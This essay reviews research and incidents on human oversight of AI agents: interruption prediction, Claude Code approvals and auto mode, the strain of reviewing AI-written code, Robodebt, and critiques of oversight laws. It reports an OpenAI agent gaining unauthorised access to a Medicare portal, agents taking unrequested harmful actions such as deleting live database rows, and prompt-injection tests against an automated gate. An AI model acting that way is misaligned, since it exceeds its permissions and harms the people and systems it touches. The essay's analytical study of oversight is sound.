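If most proposals are fine, an agent could save people time by asking only when they are likely to object. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, tried to predict those moments. They first recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt at any time.

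People stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing, kept repeating itself, or couldn't handle a website. Sometimes they had left something out of the request, such as which brand of toothpaste they wanted, and noticed only when they saw what the agent was doing. Such preferences are hard to collect in advance because people may not know they have them until they see an alternative they dislike.

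Participants also differed in how they intervened. One group almost never did. A second intervened rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. A third made short corrections and handed control back to the agent, and a fourth took turns with the agent throughout. A fixed schedule of checkpoints would probably annoy at least one of these groups.

Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. The best model was right for 85.3 percent of the actions in the test. A program that always predicts "no" would score the same, because people intervened at only about one action in seven. The published scores imply that the model correctly predicted 8 of 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not have this training, struck a worse balance between missed interventions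 and false alarms.

Finally, they built smaller models, adapted to the different groups of users, into the agent, so that it asked for input only when the model expected an intervention. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8 percent higher, on average, than earlier participants had rated the original agent. The ratings covered matters such as effort, control and whether people thought they had finished faster. Huq and colleagues call the result preliminary, and there are good reasons to agree:

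- Only 4 of the 16 had used the original agent. The other 12 were new and rated only the new one.
- Huq and colleagues combined the two groups because they found no significant differences between them. But the values they report suggest that on two of the six questions, the groups did differ by the usual 5 percent standard.
- The new agent interrupts people less often, and this alone could have raised the ratings. A comparison with an agent that asks equally rarely, but at random moments, would show whether the predictions matter.
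- Nobody reported whether participants completed more tasks correctly or caught more errors.

A more basic problem with using such a model for oversight is that it also learns when people do intervene, not when they should, so the agent won't flag mistakes that people usually overlook. If a manager never questions a forecast below 500 umbrellas, the model will learn not to ask her about those forecasts, even the wrong ones. The model could work well for questions of taste, where the user's reaction is the best available standard, but it shouldn't decide which payments need approval.

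### What people ask for

The developers of Magentic-UI, the web agent with editable plans, watched 12 people use it for an hour and then interviewed them. The participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

Half of the participants saw no need to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, which they considered low-risk. They wanted approvals for actions such as paying, sending emails and signing up for subscriptions. But two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary, so no single setting would have suited everybody. Three people found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves.

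Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague. For a restaurant recommendation, it could ask about the budget and whether the user is vegan. Two participants preferred to get all the questions at once instead of one at a time. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, and four wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. The last request is the hardest to support, because the runtime has to track which later results depended on that step.

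Participants checked the work less carefully than these wishes might suggest. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another got five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Four reviewed the work only after the agent produced its final result, and four others checked it only if something in the output looked wrong. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors people missed. Its participants had also never used the system before, and some said they didn't yet know what it could do.

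In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for projects that take hours or days, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The participants mostly described the goal to the colleague and left the method open, but they gave the AI detailed steps and often added compulsory stops. One participant, who expected an AI without such stops to "just steamroll right ahead", told it to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether it had changed its mind, and to ask at once if it was unsure about something.

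Most of this detail was a precaution. Participants would have preferred an AI that first examined the goal, pointed out what was unclear and objected to unreasonable requests. Petridis and colleagues draw three proposals from this:

| Proposal | What it is for | For an umbrella order |
|---|---|---|
| A rough draft at the start | Helps people find out what they want | A sample order with invented quantities |
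| A test run from beginning to end | Reveals how the AI will work and what it lacks | The whole process, with the connection to the supplier switched off |
| Check-ins at well-chosen moments | Brings people in at a milestone or when something is ambiguous | A question when the forecast triples |

No AI carried out these instructions, so the study shows what people expect and want from an AI, but not whether it works. The participants were also early adopters of AI, who may be more willing than most to write several pages of instructions. Early questions are a sensible request, but people also ask for control they may not use well. In the experiment with everyday tasks, participants who could edit the plan and check every action got hardly any better results.

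### Getting people to notice mistakes

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to involve people more closely. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al.) tested the hypothesis that editing a plan would make people think more critically, as debugging does for programmers, and so judge the plan more accurately. The experiment didn't support this. On average, half of the judgements were correct whether or not participants had edited the plan, and in the alarm task those who could edit judged the plan less accurately. Checking each action didn't help people judge the outcome either.

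Explanations are another popular idea, but the results are mixed. He and colleagues note that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice in some earlier studies, but not consistently. They also cite fact-checking research in which convincing explanations from language models led people to rely on the models even when the models were wrong.

A more demanding approach makes people think about the case before they accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), whom He and colleagues cite, report that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance. In the umbrella example, the screen could hide the forecast until the manager has typed in her own estimate. If she enters 300 and the system then shows 900, she has a reason to look for the festival organiser. This takes more of her time on every order, so it makes sense mainly for the expensive ones.

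Showing people what a plan will lead to may also help. For this, He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action next to each step of the plan, or letting the assistant do a complete trial run before the user decides where to step in. In the currency task, a trial run would have shown one transaction where the user had asked for two. The researchers haven't tested either idea, but far more people distrusted the outcome than the plan, which slightly favours a trial run. The test runs that Petridis and colleagues propose would serve the same purpose.

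None of this would stop people from checking less as they get tired. Participants who worked with AMBIPOM spent 70 to 171 minutes in the study, which is short compared with a working day. A store could put the riskiest orders at the start of the manager's session and limit how many she reviews in one sitting. To find out whether that is enough, it would have to place known errors throughout the queue and compare how many she catches in the first and last half hours.

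## What records of deployed systems show

Unlike the studies above, companies' logs cover real work over many months, so they can show what people do with a checkpoint once they are used to it. But the users in these logs choose how closely to supervise. The richest logs come from programming, which accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's commercial interface. Programming is also easier to supervise than most work, because people can test code before they release it.

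### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for everything. New users (those with fewer than 50 sessions) did so in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

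Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about 10 times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds.)

Automatic approval and interruptions can rise together. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, but with automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving single actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that regulators should therefore not require a person to approve every action.

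This is plausible, but the same figures could arise without anyone monitoring more closely. Turns may get longer, for example. If a user interrupts one action in 200, she interrupts about 5 percent of turns when the agent takes 10 actions per turn, and almost 9 percent when it takes 18. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and adds that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approving each action.

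Selection is another problem. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more relaxed about approvals and quicker to interrupt from their first week. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would show how much their habits had changed.

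The reasons for interrupting fit the monitoring explanation only partly. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To add missing technical context or correct the agent | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

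The first and last rows are redirection, but a user who interrupts because she is tired of waiting may not have checked anything. Anthropic also reports the trends in approval and interruption separately, so some of the people who approve everything may never look at the work, while others interrupt often.

The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, was less favourable, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The right amount of intervention depends on how often the agent needs help, so neither 5 nor 9 percent is obviously right. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they were paying less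 attention or because there was less to correct.

Anthropic could examine only individual actions, about a million of them, from agents that other companies build on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. About 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, so an action gate for those alone would stop about one action in 125. These estimates are rough because Claude classified the actions. It sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none, and it couldn't distinguish real actions from tests.

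### Who makes which decisions

A user who approves every command may still have little influence if the agent has already decided what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. For each session, a model listed the important decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

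This division also affects how often the agent reports back. When users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, the agent took about 8 actions per turn. When the agent made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

Counting decisions doesn't show how important each one is. In the umbrella pipeline, the manager might decide to restock, choose the supplier and set the delivery date, and leave only the quantity to the agent. She would have made three of the four decisions, but the quantity is the one that goes wrong.

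Users who knew their subject got more work out of each prompt. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt for users Claude rated as novices and 12 for those it rated as experts. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, the gap shrank to 9 percent more actions for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, or about 40 percent from bottom to top.

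These figures are another reason to be cautious about the rise in interruptions. Expertise in a subject differs from experience with Claude Code, but if turns also lengthened from 5 to 12 actions as users gained experience, a rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns interrupted would mean fewer interruptions per action.

Expertise seems to matter most when something goes wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests, 4 percent of novices and 15 percent of experts still reached a success verifiable from the logs. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The expertise of the person at a checkpoint may therefore matter more than the number of checkpoints. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a smooth session may make the user look more expert.

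### Reading a 97 percent approval rate

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action. In its August 2026 explanation of why it made automated permission decisions the default, Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, but says such a high rate suggests that many people approve them by reflex.

The rate alone can't support that. In the notation of the cost models, with bad requests in place of errors, the approval rate is

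1 − *p d* − (1 − *p*) *f*.

Very different reviewers can produce the same result:

| | Bad requests (*p*) | Bad requests refused (*d*) | Good requests refused (*f*) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Careless user | 20% | 15% | 0% | 97% |
| Fussy user with a safe agent | 0.1% | 50% | 3% | 97% |

The careful user lets nothing bad through, while the careless one approves 17 bad requests in every 100.

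Users' settings are better evidence that people find the requests tiresome. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so without an automated gate, many people would have had no gate at all.

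### Testing people against an automated gate

Anthropic measured detection directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while auto mode, the company's automated gate, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent).

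| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person after the automated gate would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the gate let through. That is about 5 percent, well below the testers' overall detection rate, so people and the gate tended to miss the same commands. Adding a tired reviewer after a good automated gate may therefore catch few additional errors.

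This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97 percent, though it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. (In the company's earlier tests, described above, the gate raised few false alarms but missed a larger share of bad actions than it did here.)

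The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, and it is consistent with the decline in checking among people who edited plans with AMBIPOM. But testers who click quickly also get through more requests, so part of the drop may come from quick clickers making up a larger share of those who reached 50.

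Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

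These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of only the flagged sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the auto ones. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto ones would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto may have had safer projects or written clearer instructions.

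Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code and presents auto mode as a way to leave its newest models running for hours. Two outside firms also tested the gate, but Anthropic worked with one and commissioned the other, and neither firm compared the gate with human reviewers. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the gate in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

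Trajectory Labs tried to trick agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the protection came from the models rather than the checks.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines customers' Claude Code logs with data on the code they produce, so outsiders can study supervision without relying on Anthropic's analysis. But it focuses on the longest turns, which are not typical of daily use.

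The case for auto mode is therefore fairly good for routine programming, where the alternative is a reviewer who has stopped reading or no reviewer at all. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Payments and supplier orders may also need human review, since nobody has run this comparison for them.

### More finished work to review

According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode also produce about 25 percent more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews first. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made this comparison, and people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for AI tools in general at one company, where early adopters had produced far more pull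 requests than other developers before they adopted the tools.

The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged into the shared code per engineer. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

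Every extra pull request needed a final review. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company met most of the extra demand with automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
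| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent while the total tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers with double the load probably didn't read each change as closely as before, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading, as with the permission requests.

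Reviews also took longer. After adjusting for author, month and size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to being merged or closed. The slowest tenth of those that received written comments took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Average waiting times hide this because the company let more and more work skip the queue. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster.

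The available measures of quality changed less than one might expect:

- **Merge rate.** It fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. That may be too generous, because the share that did not get merged rose from 9 to 15 percent.
- **Revert rate.** A revert undoes an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.
- **Later fixes.** Developers followed AI-authored changes with bug fixes a little more often than other changes, but they followed them with new features more often too. They seem to have been busier, not busier repairing things.

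The company's records show no sudden drop in quality after people began reviewing a smaller share of the code. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had added little, or the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. But these measures depend on somebody noticing defects, so the revert rate could also stay low because fewer people are reading the code and finding mistakes. Reverts and merges also don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain in two years.

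*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears in results weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes mainly from a few very active people.

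The same paper found much lower review rates among a group it calls fleet operators, with a quarterly median of 40 percent in repositories that stayed active throughout. But even in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, people reviewed only about half of this group's work. Much of the difference between this group and everyone else therefore can't be due to agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If newcomers make more mistakes, their pull requests need more scrutiny, though they may also have had smaller tasks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones,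 although four of the five agents it studied drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents may get narrower tasks, which could explain why it found faster merging rather than the delays at He and colleagues' company.

### A breach discovered weeks later

When nobody stops an action in time, logs may still reveal it afterwards. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

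| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

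Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister criticised the company for the delay, and the government began investigating why its own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that by November the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

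Almost a month of the delay came after OpenAI had recorded the incident, so searching the logs faster would not have shortened that part. An audit needs deadlines both for finding the problem and for telling the people affected.

### Finding causes in logs

Even very detailed logs leave much room for disagreement about causes. He and colleagues estimated how much AI raised output by comparing each developer's pull requests before and after adopting it, with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a baseline. They estimated an average increase of 42 percent with their basic model and 22 percent after accounting for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Under one stricter method, the estimate was about 14 percent and no longer clearly different from zero.

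They couldn't use this design to study the company-wide decline in human review, because the whole company changed at once, leaving no comparison group. Over the same period, AI models improved, automated review spread and the number of pull requests tripled. Nobody can tell from these records what the revert rate would have been if people had kept reviewing 89 percent of the changes.

Permission logs have a similar gap. They don't show what damage a refused command would have done, and the approval of a harmful command looks like any other if nobody discovers the harm.

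Anthropic's change of default on 14 August 2026 moved many users who hadn't asked for it to auto mode. Comparing the same accounts before and after that date would avoid some of the selection problem, though new models or different projects could also change the results. It would be better to switch some accounts, chosen at random, a month before others, and to have outsiders count the serious mistakes in all sessions instead of only the flagged ones.

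## Public decisions: participation, appeals and legal duties

When a department reclaims a welfare payment or a charity chooses which food pantry gets a delivery, the people affected seldom operate the pipeline, so they can't press "deny" to stop a decision. They may be able to help set the rules beforehand or appeal afterwards, and both have been tried in practice.

### How stakeholders wrote a rule for sharing out food

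*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters, pantries and similar organisations. An employee called a dispatcher chooses which organisation receives each donation, sometimes for more than 100 donations in a day. Dispatchers often chose convenient recipients, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

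The charity wanted an algorithm that would distribute the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers. Lee and colleagues let the people involved settle that trade-off. Their 23 participants included 3 from the charity's staff, 8 from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors.

1. **Factors.** From earlier interviews, the researchers took eight factors, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation serves, and the weeks since its last donation.
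2. **Comparisons.** Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose who should get the food. A program then learned how much weight that person gave each factor. A recipient's score is the sum of weight × factor, with different weights for each participant.
3. **Written rules.** Fifteen participants also assigned points to the factors by hand.
4. **Choice of model.** These 15 compared their two models without knowing which was which, and looked at cases where the models disagreed. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
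5. **Voting.** For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients. If there are *m* of them, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place none. This is known as the Borda rule.
6. **Decision.** A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points, along with how each group ranked them, and picks one.

Suppose one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B wins. If the first model has three votes and the second has one, A gets 6 points and B gets 5, so A wins.

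The number of votes therefore matters, and participants helped set that too. On average, they wanted staff to get 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Since only three employees took part, each had more than eight times as many votes as a donor.

How participants were asked also affected their answers. When choosing between pairs, one employee emphasised travel time because the choices reminded her of her daily work, but the rules she wrote by hand favoured poorer areas. She went with the model learned from the pairs. Eight people left before participants compared their models, but their learned models were still used to vote in the final version.

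Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all receive the same, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
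| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food went to more organisations and poorer areas, and the drives became slightly shorter. However, the study didn't test an algorithm with weights set only by the researchers or the staff, so it can't show how much participation contributed to these changes. Some of the effect probably comes from the computer considering every open organisation, whereas a busy dispatcher tends to remember the ones she used last week. The simulation also left out the dispatcher's final choice and applied only some of the practical limits she faces. When *WeBuildAI* was published, the researchers had not yet tried the system in daily use.

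Participants said that being consulted made the algorithm seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The charity had no contact details for those people, for privacy reasons, and Lee and colleagues thought those people knew too little about how the deliveries worked.

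### Whether the input binds anyone

The participants in Pittsburgh determined the ranking, but the dispatcher still chose from the list. Nearly all of them wanted the dispatcher to make that choice. One employee pointed out that a computer will never know who at which organisation loves peaches and makes peach pies.

Other recent projects give participants more power, or less:

| Project | What people contributed | What it decided |
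|---|---|---|
| *Komitee Equal Shares* | Settings for an algorithm that divides a budget between projects | Which projects could get money |
| *WeBuildAI* | Models that vote on each donation | The ranking, but not the final choice |
| *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* | Parts of an AI system | How the system works, but not who runs it |
| *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* | An outside view of a city's system | Nothing directly |

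In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a committee of citizens defines fields of spending, which the algorithm then uses in its calculation. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt listing how the algorithm spent their share of the budget. This makes it hard for officials to consult people and then quietly ignore them.

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), many people supplied components, but the researchers assembled and operated the systems themselves. They stress that this is not collective governance, and suggest that contributors' models could vote as in Pittsburgh. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), ombudsmen and civil-society groups examined a municipal system through the city's public register of algorithms. An exercise like this may uncover a problem, but it doesn't oblige the city to fix it. The outsiders also depend on the register, and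 much of its content comes from the official in charge of the system.

Advice is still worth having, provided people know it is only advice. *The Right to AI* warns of "participation fatigue" when officials consult people repeatedly and nothing changes. If the input is binding, a mistake in the agreed rule passes every later check, as with the constraints discussed earlier. Participants also cannot make an unlawful rule lawful by voting for it.

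### Robodebt: a wrong rule applied half a million times

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of automation applying such a rule. It matched data and applied fixed rules, and was not AI in the modern sense. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's finding that these rules would stay in place until people changed them.

The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's data was yearly. As Information Age explains, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, it raised a debt.

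In an invented example, a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reports zero income for every fortnight on benefits, but the system's averaging makes it look as if she hid $1,000 each time.

Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Automation removed most of that work, and the department aimed to process as many cases in a week as it had previously handled in a year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

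It became the recipient's job to investigate the mismatch, explain it, and find payslips or bank statements as proof. If she couldn't, the average could stand. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so someone contacted in late 2016 might have needed six-year-old payslips. She could also ask for a formal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but by then she was contesting an official debt.

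| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | The pilot begins |
| End of 2016 | The scheme faces heavy public criticism |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely from averaged income |
| 2020 | It settles a class action and cancels all debts based on averaging |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission reports |

Correcting the scheme took more than four and a half years from the pilot and almost three from the first wave of criticism. By then, 526,000 people had received debt notices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging had neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act.

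### What appeals repaired

Appeals worked for some people. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept sending notices to other people.

Suppose 5 percent of people with incorrect debts appeal, and all of them win. The tribunal has made no mistakes, but 95 percent of the incorrect debts still stand. To correct the rest, someone with the power to change the rule behind them has to notice that the rulings all concern that rule.

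The Commission recommended that the agency identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications. If these decisions are not published, the next recipient has to work out the same argument from scratch.

Most people with a wrong debt had to wait until 2020, when the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging, whether or not the person had appealed.

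No court could reverse some of the harm. A refund returns the money, but people had taken out loans or drawn on their pensions to pay debts they didn't owe. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

An appeal can be weaker still if the reviewer has no power to decide the case. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that reviewers of some current automated assessments in Australia can only order the system to assess the person again. If that is correct, someone who objects to the rule itself will have the same rule applied again.

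### What an earlier checkpoint might have stopped

Whether a human check before each notice would have helped depends on what the reviewer had to check.

| Checkpoint | Question for the reviewer | What happens to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Before the notice, on the calculation | Is $26,000 ÷ 26 equal to $1,000? | She gets the notice |
| Before the notice, on the evidence | What did she earn in each fortnight? | She gets no notice |
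| Before the launch, on the law | Does the Act allow a debt based on an average? | Nobody gets such a notice |
| After the first tribunal rulings | Should the department go on using this rule? | Depends on the date of her notice |

Even if the first reviewer were alert, well trained and never wrong about the arithmetic, she would still approve every unlawful debt. The scheme's history offers some evidence for this. BTW Media describes several versions, including a manual one in 2015 and later ones that involved staff more. Averaging remained in use until November 2019, so adding staff did not by itself fix the rule.

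The second reviewer would have caught the student's case, because payslips would have shown that she earned nothing while on benefits. But handling a year's cases every week would have required about 52 times as many reviews. The department would have had to hire many more people or send far fewer notices, and either would have reduced the scheme's projected savings, which the Commission found were unreal.

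The legal check takes the least work of the four because one answer covers every case. People raised concerns about legality before the Cabinet adopted the scheme, but officials set them aside. The Commission therefore recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. If the social services department leaves legal advice in draft, it should have to record why within three months. A checkpoint needs someone with the power to stop the project, or at least a record that makes the warning awkward to ignore.

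A constraint such as "never raise a debt from averaged income alone" would also have worked, and software could have enforced it from the first day. The government announced roughly this rule in November 2019.

### Green's argument against relying on a reviewer

In response to cases like this, many laws require a person to oversee automated decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that do so. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input.

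Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies ask for. If a law restricts only solely automated decisions, an agency can escape it by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the US detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. None of the policies define "meaningful" oversight, and many recommend explanations, which can make people trust wrong advice more.

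His second argument is that when policymakers believe in oversight anyway, agencies can use it to deflect criticism of their algorithms. An agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then answer any criticism by saying that the staff make the final decision. This makes it harder for critics to question whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who used the algorithm.

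Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it changes no sentences, and if it does change some, the court can't assume that judges would have imposed the same sentences without it.

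He would replace the general rule with a two-stage process that he calls institutional oversight. In the first stage, the agency has to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses should be banned outright. For the others, the role of the algorithm depends on how reliable it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement:

| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
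| Unreliable algorithm | Mainly people; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Reliable algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to test how well they do it. Green suggests experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system. The agency would then monitor how often those officials override it and for whom. In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

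### How well the argument holds up

The best reply to Green is that some reviewers have facts the system lacks. An investigator with a stack of payslips doesn't have to predict better than the algorithm, and neither does the manager who knows about the festival. By contrast, much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the official can't look up the answer and may guess worse than the algorithm. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better designs may help, such as asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's.

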